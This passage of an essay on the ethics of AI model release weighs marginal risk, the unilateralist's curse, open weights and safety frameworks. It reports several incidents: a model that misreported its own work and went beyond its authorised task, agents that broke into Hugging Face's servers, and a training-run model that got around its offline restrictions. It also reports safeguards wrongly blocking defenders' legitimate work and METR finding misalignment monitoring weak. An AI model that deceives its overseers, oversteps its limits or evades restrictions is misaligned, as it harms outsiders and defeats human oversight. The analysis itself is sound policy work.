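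The answer depends on what release is compared with. Suppose attackers now break into 1,000 small organisations a year. If a developer offered its model as a supervised service, they would break into 1,100, and if it published the weights, 1,300. Publishing therefore adds 300 break-ins compared with keeping the model private, but only 200 compared with running the service. If a rival had already published a similar model and raised the number to 1,250, publishing a second one would bring it to 1,300, adding only 50.

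A developer can make the marginal risk of a release look small by comparing the new system with one that few criminals can use. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports a test in which GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on Google Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. Compared with Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 added nothing new. But Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so most criminals had never had anything like it.

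Baselines also change quickly, so a release that would add a lot of risk today might add little by next summer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with the best closed models of half a year earlier.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. An analyst names a specific threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily people could defend against it, and states the assumptions. Only one of the seven earlier studies they examined did all of this. Their preliminary analysis found a considerable marginal risk from open models that make fake sexual images of real people, and a low one from open models that find software flaws. The judgment about software flaws was reasonable in 2024, when they knew of no criminals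 who had successfully used open models to find them, but the Firefox experiment suggests it is now out of date.

A developer can't decide whether to release a model from its marginal risk alone, because marginal risk leaves out the benefits of releasing the model and the downsides of holding it back.

A more serious problem is that small increases add up. Suppose there are 1,000 break-ins, and six companies then publish models one after another, each adding 50 more. A rule that allows any release adding no more than 50 would permit all six, bringing the total to 1,300, even though it would have forbidden a single model that added 300. Bengio and colleagues make this objection, and Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

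We could avoid the problem by always measuring from the original 1,000, but this can mislead a company whose rivals have already done most of the damage. If it holds back its model because of the full 300, it may give up real benefits and prevent only 50 break-ins. A fixed baseline is better for judging a rule that every company will follow, but the effect of one company's choice is better measured from the latest baseline.

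### Ten developers and one bad release

Suppose ten developers have similar models, and each wants to publish the weights only if doing so would make the world better. In fact, it would make the world worse, with a value of −1. Each developer estimates this value independently, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between −3 and 1. Each developer has a 31 percent chance of overestimating the value by more than 1 and therefore thinking the release is good.

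The weights stay private only if all ten developers get the answer right. The chance that at least one gets it wrong and publishes is:

1 − 0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.975

So a release that most of the developers correctly think is harmful has a 97.5 percent chance of going ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The most optimistic member of the group decides for everybody, so it can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859, when many other people could have done so but hadn't, because he thought a few could do little harm.

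The curse mainly affects open weights, since everyone can get them once one developer publishes them. It also makes marginal risk misleading, because each developer's own release seems to add very little risk when there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of the other nine will publish anyway.

If the developers shared their estimates and published only when the average of all ten was positive, the chance of a bad release would fall to about 6 percent. If they can't talk to each other, each can demand stronger evidence. If each publishes only when its own estimate is above 3, the bad release goes ahead about 21 percent of the time, while a good one with a value of +1 still has an 82 percent chance. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues on similar grounds that people who allow for their own fallibility largely avoid the problem.

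Real developers' errors probably aren't independent. If all developers rely on the same safety tests and make the same mistake, the chance of a bad release is only 31 percent, however many developers there are. But they also make money from releases. If this raised every estimate by 1, each developer would have a 50 percent chance of approving the bad release, and if their errors were independent, at least one would almost certainly release it.

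Developers could also agree to let somebody else decide. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) observe that even an arbitrary rule, such as leaving the decision to the tallest person, would remove the group's bias towards acting, though they prefer to rely on laws and institutions.

Requiring everyone to agree would create the opposite problem. If any of the ten could block a release with a value of +1, the chance that somebody blocked it would also be 97.5 percent. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support deferring to the group. People who published against their colleagues' wishes have sometimes been right. But colleagues can usually correct a mistaken theory, whereas nobody can recall published weights, so there is more reason to defer here than in most of science.

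### A 2 percent risk, many times

Repeated releases create a similar problem when each carries a small risk of catastrophe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction that a person would accept in return for continuing to develop AI. He sets his own at 2 percent and argues that other dangers could also wipe us out and that AI might save us from them.

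Häggström warns against applying such a figure to one release at a time. If a 2 percent risk of extinction is acceptable for one model, it is presumably also acceptable for the next one and for each model a competitor releases. The chance of surviving *n* such releases is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 82 percent after 10 releases and 49 percent after 35. By then, extinction would be more likely than not, even though no developer had exceeded the limit.

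This assumes that the risk of each release is independent of the others, but the danger may depend mostly on one unknown fact, such as whether a common training method gives models hostile goals. If so, each safe release is some evidence that the method does not, which lowers the estimated risk of the next release. The evidence is weaker if the next model is much more capable, because a model might act on hostile goals only once it could succeed.

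Aaronson's figure was for AI development as a whole, so a developer who accepts it has to divide it among all releases. To keep the total at 2 percent over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06 percent, or 1 in 1,700. Nobody has decided how competing companies should share this risk, and no company can stop its rivals from exceeding their shares.

### Open weights: for and against

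An important argument for openness is that it makes people less dependent on a few companies. A company that runs a model as a service decides what it may be used for, how much it costs and which countries can have it. Even if the company decides well, its customers depend on its goodwill, which is what people object to in domination. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights let many more people decide what counts as acceptable behaviour for a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power.

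People defending against cyberattacks sometimes need a model that won't refuse their requests. When OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with closed models, including Claude. CBS News reports that the models' safeguards misclassified this work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. A hospital can also run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and speakers of a neglected language can adapt one to their language.

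Open-weight models can be cheap to use even for people who don't own the hardware to run them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any cloud company can host an open model, and that competition between hosts pushes prices down towards the cost of computing.

One argument for restricting release is that attackers get the same tools as defenders. A thief needs to find only one flaw in a small clinic's software, while the clinic has to fix them all and may take months to install an update. A developer that publishes its model also loses the means of discovering misuse. Anthropic could find and ban the people misusing Claude only because the model was running under its supervision. Some of the benefits don't require publication, since a company can give researchers and defenders special access.

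People who favour restricting access to models can also question how much independence open weights provide. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report in which Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for running Kimi K3, one of the largest open models. Few people who download such a model can run it themselves. But the same obstacle stops many attackers, and people without the chips can rent the model from a host, so the hardware requirement doesn't clearly support either side.

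The record so far doesn't settle the argument. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his view from before October 2026 that even open weights for Claude Mythos would have sped up existing risks without creating a new kind of disaster. More than a month after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, there was little public evidence of change. Then a wave of serious software flaws came to light, in what some people called "Black October". Lambert mostly stands by his argument but is now nervous about it. These reports may mean that attackers are getting stronger, that defenders are finding problems sooner, or both.

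Some developers try to remove a model's most dangerous abilities before releasing it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model scored 81.0 percent on an internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without these measures (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The reduction is modest, and the new model still did better than its predecessor. It also makes the model less useful to defenders, who need much the same skills to find flaws before attackers do.

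### One model, three forms of release

To assess the flaw-finding model as a whole, we can imagine that it affects 100 people. Twenty depend on large firms for services such as banking and medical care. Fifty depend on small organisations such as clinics and schools, and ten of them become victims of attackers. The other thirty live in poorer countries. The table gives invented figures for each person's well-being. As with the self-driving vans, we assume that a unit means the same for everyone.

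| Group | People | No release | Partners | Service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of large firms | 20 | 60 | 63 | 63 | 62 |
| Users of small organisations | 40 | 50 | 51 | 54 | 55 |
| Attackers' victims | 10 | 50 | 51 | 47 | 32 |
| People abroad | 30 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Total | 100 | 4,300 | 4,440 | 4,550 | 4,540 |

If the developer releases the system to partners, large firms repair their own systems and also fix widely used software, which helps everyone a little, assuming users get the fixes before attackers can exploit the flaws. If the developer offers the system as a service, clinics and schools can check their own software, but some attackers evade supervision. Of the three options, releasing the weights openly helps people abroad most, because engineers there can adapt the model for local hospitals. It also helps attackers most, and large firms have to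 spend more on defence.

| Rule | Best form of release | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Service | 4,550 against 4,540 for open weights |
| Majority | Open weights | 70 of the 100 people do best |
| Pareto | Partners beat no release; no other ranking | Every other move makes somebody worse off |
| Kaldor-Hicks | Service | Moving to open weights gains 160 and loses 170 |
| Prioritarian, with square roots | Open weights | 663.7 against 662.0 for the service |
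| Worst-off | Open weights | The worst-off have 26, against 22 with the service |
| Largest complaint | Partners | The service costs each victim 4; its absence costs others at most 3 |

The only verdict that holds under every rule is that releasing the model to partners is better than not releasing it. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) look for conclusions like this one, which people with many different moral views can accept. A developer can act on them without first settling which rule is correct.

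The choice between the service and open weights depends on which moral rule the developer uses. In the town with the self-driving vans, giving priority to the worse off protected the people who lost. Here it favours open weights, the riskiest form of release, because the people abroad are worse off than the victims, even after the attacks. The totals differ by only 10 units, so a small error in the figures could reverse the utilitarian verdict.

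These verdicts are based on how people's lives turn out, when we know who the victims are. Beforehand, each of the fifty people who depend on small organisations has a one-in-five chance of becoming a victim. Their expected well-being is 51 with partners, 52.6 with the service and 50.4 with open weights. Nobody expects to lose if the developer moves from partners to the service, so every rule would allow it. Even the rule of minimising the largest complaint now favours open weights over the service, because people abroad would miss out on 4 units under the service, while nobody expects to lose more than 2.2 under open weights.

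The result also depends on who can use the model. If high costs meant that open weights raised people abroad to only 23, the total for open weights would be 100 units below the total for the service, and the prioritarian rule would then rank the service higher. The figures also leave out the value of independence. Someone who thinks it is bad for thirty people to depend on a foreign company's goodwill has a further reason to favour open weights, even if those people's lives would go equally well under the service.

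Releasing to partners first can reduce the disagreement. Suppose partners have three months to repair the most common software before the company publishes the weights, and each victim then ends up at 40 instead of 32. If the others lose almost nothing by waiting, the total for open weights rises to 4,620, so open weights are now also better on the utilitarian sum. Stopping at partners is still better if we judge by the largest complaint once the outcomes are known, because each victim loses 11 units and nobody abroad gains more than 5.

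The three months are useful only if no rival publishes a similar model first. If one already has, withholding the company's own weights protects few of the victims, because they face much the same attacks anyway. Barry estimates that a developer with the best closed model has about half a year before an open one catches up.

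## Whose interests have AI developers counted in actual release decisions?

In April 2026 Anthropic faced almost the same choice as the imaginary company with the flaw-finding model. Its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, was extremely good at breaking into software. Companies usually publish enough to show whom they worried about, who got access and who made the decision, and from that we can often work out who still faced the risk. They don't publish tables of everyone's well-being, so we can't check how Anthropic weighed one group against another.

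### Mythos Preview and a nine-week head start

Anthropic published the main record, *Project Glasswing*, on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and thought the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

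So Anthropic kept the model off general sale. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

This reasoning includes the interests of nearly everyone who depends on software. A clinic that has never heard of Mythos is safer if a partner repairs the operating system the clinic uses. But the launch partners were mostly large American companies, and a bank outside the group had to wait for others to make repairs. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that German banks were consulting the authorities and security experts about the risks.

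Anthropic made the release decision itself, although it had been discussing the model with US officials. It also argued that the US and its allies needed to keep a decisive lead in AI. Americans may have good reason to want that lead, but someone in a country outside the alliance could reasonably see it as a loss.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence on how much danger Anthropic avoided by restricting Mythos Preview. It combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability into one index, on which the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests measured how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack.

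Finding flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence about it was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

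Defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also need to exploit them. If the big advance was in exploiting flaws, the defenders Anthropic left out lost less than it seemed, because they could search with older models, whereas criminals would have gained a great deal from an open launch. This supports Anthropic's decision. It also suggests that a school or clinic lacked money for the search more than access to this particular model, but the free use went to the organisations in the project.

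Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations. A week later it began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic released its counterpart, Mythos 5, to those who already had Mythos Preview. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that both new models cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

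The safeguards had drawbacks for honest customers. Anthropic told users when the weaker model was answering, and would keep business customers' data for 30 days to help it deal with misuse, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A hospital that wanted to use the model therefore gave up some privacy to protect other people. A freelance security tester might get the weaker model's answer to a legitimate question. In October Anthropic expanded a programme that lets security professionals apply for fewer restrictions, with three levels of access.

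Defenders had a 63-day head start between the two launches. Anthropic had promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, so Fable 5 could go on sale before that report was due. Finding 10,000 flaws protects users only once the flaws are repaired and users install the repairs. Anyone still running unrepaired software in June was relying on Fable 5's safeguards.

### Holding back a model that exceeded its instructions

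Developers sometimes release a model despite its dangerous abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, though it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and planned to give the most advanced hacking features only to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

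OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

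OpenAI faced a trade-off between the user's interests and everyone else's. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). Persistence is good for the person who sets the task but can be bad for a stranger whose computer stands in the way, like the employer whose password the flight-booking agent found. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

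OpenAI gave up some revenue by delaying the model, and the delay protected people who weren't customers but whom the model might have harmed. The delay also served the model's users, because an assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product, so we can't tell how much OpenAI would sacrifice for outsiders alone.

An unreleased model can also harm outsiders. According to Fortune (2026), a model that OpenAI had neither released nor named played a key role when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. OpenAI later deactivated the model. On 20 September, another research model, meant to work offline, got around its restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. Rai adds that an experimental model had accessed an Australian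 health database.

The patients in such a database can't avoid the risk by refusing to use ChatGPT. OpenAI responded by pausing the training of its most capable models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access, and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before it reaches the public. These precautions protect people whom a release decision alone would miss.

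### An open-weight model trained to be dangerous

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 because it wanted to run more safety tests. According to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the reason that nobody can take weights back after publication. OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, that August.

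OpenAI's researchers described the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). A criminal could retrain the published model, so the researchers retrained it themselves to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on contests that require breaking into a system and retrieving hidden text.

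The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" danger level. Compared with other open models, it might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it didn't advance the frontier by much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The researchers compared gpt-oss with o3 to show that, even without safeguards, gpt-oss was less capable than o3, which was itself below the danger level. This reasoning didn't depend on criminals already having o3, so it doesn't matter that o3 ran under OpenAI's supervision and gpt-oss would not. The comparison with other open models does estimate marginal risk.

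OpenAI therefore gave great weight in this decision to the potential victims of a pandemic or a major cyberattack. These tests did not cover people who might suffer smaller harms, such as someone whose former partner uses an unsupervised model to write convincing threats. Outside experts reviewed the method, but OpenAI made the decision, which gave access to everyone with a suitable computer.

### A system that nobody finished

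AI systems that sort job applicants or flag suspicious payments are far more common than ones that look for flaws in operating systems, and the organisations building them sometimes decide to stop. Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why in *To Build or Not to Build?*, analysing 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents and asking people who build AI about their own projects.

One of these people had worked on a system to identify operations with a high risk of labour abuse. The comments on the project mention fishing vessels. The system would have grouped similar operations together so that investigators could look more closely at the suspicious ones. The team abandoned the project while still working out how to turn the problem into something a computer could measure.

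The respondent listed discrimination, privacy and the loss of human control among the reasons. If the system had wrongly associated some group of vessels with abuse, innocent operators and their crews could have lost work. But the team also couldn't measure what it wanted to predict and had trouble getting reliable examples of abuse, and people it consulted advised against building the system. We can't tell whether fear of discrimination alone would have stopped a system that worked well.

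Abandoning it may also have been bad for someone, such as a worker trapped on an abusive ship who might have benefited from an inspection. The respondent said the team might try again in close partnership with organisations on the front line, which would be a sensible way to hear from both groups. This is the only one of the four cases where we know that feedback from people consulted about the system counted against building it, though we don't know who those people were.

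Complaints usually come after release. In the incident database, 77 of the 91 abandoned systems were already in use when their owners gave them up. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 cases, and 41 of those involved bias or discrimination. But incident databases tend to collect scandals. Among the 12 abandoned projects that respondents described, technical problems, money and changing priorities were more common reasons than ethics. Respondents also described five systems that they thought their organisations should have abandoned but didn't.

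The timing of a company's decision matters as much as its motive to the people a system might harm. An applicant whom a biased system rejected in March gains little when the company withdraws the system in June.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Since 2025, developers have also had to satisfy written rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI published one document to cover both (OpenAI, 2026).

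SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses nearly the same threshold but mentions deaths and not serious injuries. The company's older Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, set a much higher threshold, and the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed used a different scale. Dividing the money in each threshold by the number of people gives very different dollar amounts per person.

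| Threshold | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues' "catastrophic" level | 1 million killed | $100 billion | $100,000 |

These thresholds mark the point at which a risk becomes serious enough for special treatment, and nobody chose them to put a price on a life. Still, someone who uses the last scale to compare a financial risk with a risk to life will give money about a thousand times as much weight, relative to lives, as someone who uses the Preparedness Framework.

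The requirement that the harm occur in a *single incident* has a larger effect. Suppose a model helps criminals commit 10,000 separate frauds, each costing its victim $200,000. The total loss is $2 billion, but no single fraud comes close to the threshold. One attack that cost $1.1 billion would exceed it. So SB 53 adds up different people's losses only if they result from the same incident.

The threshold doesn't protect each individual from serious harm either. If 40 people died in one incident, each would have as strong a complaint as any victim of an incident that killed 60. A legislature has practical reasons for drawing the line somewhere, and other laws deal with smaller harms. Legal concerns, often about data protection or laws against discrimination in housing and hiring, contributed to about two-fifths of the abandonments in Chappidi and Singh's incident cases.

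European law focuses more on individuals after something has gone wrong than before release. Under the AI Act, one person's death can count as a serious incident, and the code gives a company ten days to report a death involving its model. Before release, companies should assess four main dangers under the code: large cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over a model. The code sets no threshold for the number of deaths, and each company defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable.

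Both sets of rules allow for considering how much harm AI adds. SB 53 excludes risks from information that people could easily find without AI. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks whether a model gives a beginner meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, small increases from one model to the next can't add up unnoticed.

In April 2025, however, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first check that any adjustment wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism. Such a clause makes sense for one company acting alone, but if every company has one, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them.

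In its test for acceptable risk, OpenAI considers how likely and how large the harm is and whether its safeguards are sufficient, but not the model's benefits. If the remaining risk is too high, it won't release the model without further protection, even if the model could cure a disease. A model with low enough risk can pass without benefiting anyone much. The test is therefore much closer to a right against serious risk than to a utilitarian sum of benefits and harms.

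OpenAI's staff make an overall judgment about whether a model's risks are acceptable, without a numerical threshold. People who expect the model to do a lot of good may find its risks easier to accept. If a company listed the benefits publicly, outsiders could at least see how much they had influenced the decision.

SB 53 also doesn't give the state the power to approve each release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the law's strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A single fine would be at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. This may be too small to matter, compared with the fine that stopped the race between the two imaginary developers, though a company might worry more about its reputation.

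### What outsiders could check

A framework protects people only if somebody can check whether the company has judged the risks correctly. Epoch AI relied on public evidence, which caused some confusion. Some people had concluded that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but their results came from an early version, and the version that partners received in April was much stronger. Even a careful outside tester can reach the wrong conclusion about a release if the developer supplies a different version of the model.

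Governments can sometimes check a developer's claims directly. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. This independently supported Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable. But we can't judge from a test of hacking skill whether Anthropic chose the right partners.

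In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims Anthropic didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agrees that the risk was probably low as of July. But METR thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe.

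This agreement is worrying because the reason for it will disappear as the models improve. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples, left out of the public version by Anthropic, that made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

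A reader of the public report would have been too optimistic, and only an outsider with special access could discover this. METR deserves credit for publishing its doubts, and Anthropic for allowing the access. But METR couldn't block a release, and it reviewed one kind of risk without addressing whether people who would never use Claude should have to bear it.

### Who had a formal say?

The US government was the outsider with the most influence. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with the government approving access customer by customer, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026). This gave American voters some influence through their elected president but gave people in other countries none, as would an American vote on AI.

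OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can review decisions, and a board committee of the foundation that controls the company can oversee them. Under its framework, the company "may" ask outside experts for advice. Potential victims have no right to take part, though an expert on biological weapons, for example, can speak up for them.

SB 53 gives ordinary people a small formal role by requiring the state to provide a way for them, as well as developers, to report critical safety incidents. A report can lead to an investigation and perhaps prevent the next incident, but the person making it may already have been hurt. Voters in California and Europe also had a say through the legislatures that passed the laws, which is some protection against domination, but nobody asked them about any particular model. Meeting Häggström's demand for democratic consent would require much more.

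### An agreed limit on intelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that every leading developer be subject to limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going beyond each limit. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

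Their argument is about control as well as harm. They think that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it, and they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control. This gives weight to people's interest in governing themselves, which they could lose while staying healthy and rich, so a count of deaths or dollars would miss the loss.

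Altman and Brockman also had a competitive reason for proposing shared limits. They wrote that OpenAI's pause in September had put it at a disadvantage and that they didn't know whether other companies were following comparable standards. Shared limits would spare careful companies that disadvantage, as the fine did in the imaginary race. The competitive motive doesn't count against the proposal, since a rule is more likely to last if the companies bound by it also benefit.

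OpenAI wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Without an answer, a few companies could end up making that decision themselves.

The proposed yardstick is *perplexity*, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

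perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of words in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual i-th word. In practice, models work with pieces of words. If a model gives the correct next word probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had guessed among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

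This measure is attractive because it is a single number that tends to improve as models become more capable. But it depends on which text a company uses and how it divides that text into pieces. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that results are hard to compare between companies. It also reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code.

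Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it could also push companies towards reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks rather than for predicting text. A company at the limit could keep its model's perplexity the same and use this training to make the model much better at hacking. The people whose software it could break into would then be in more danger.
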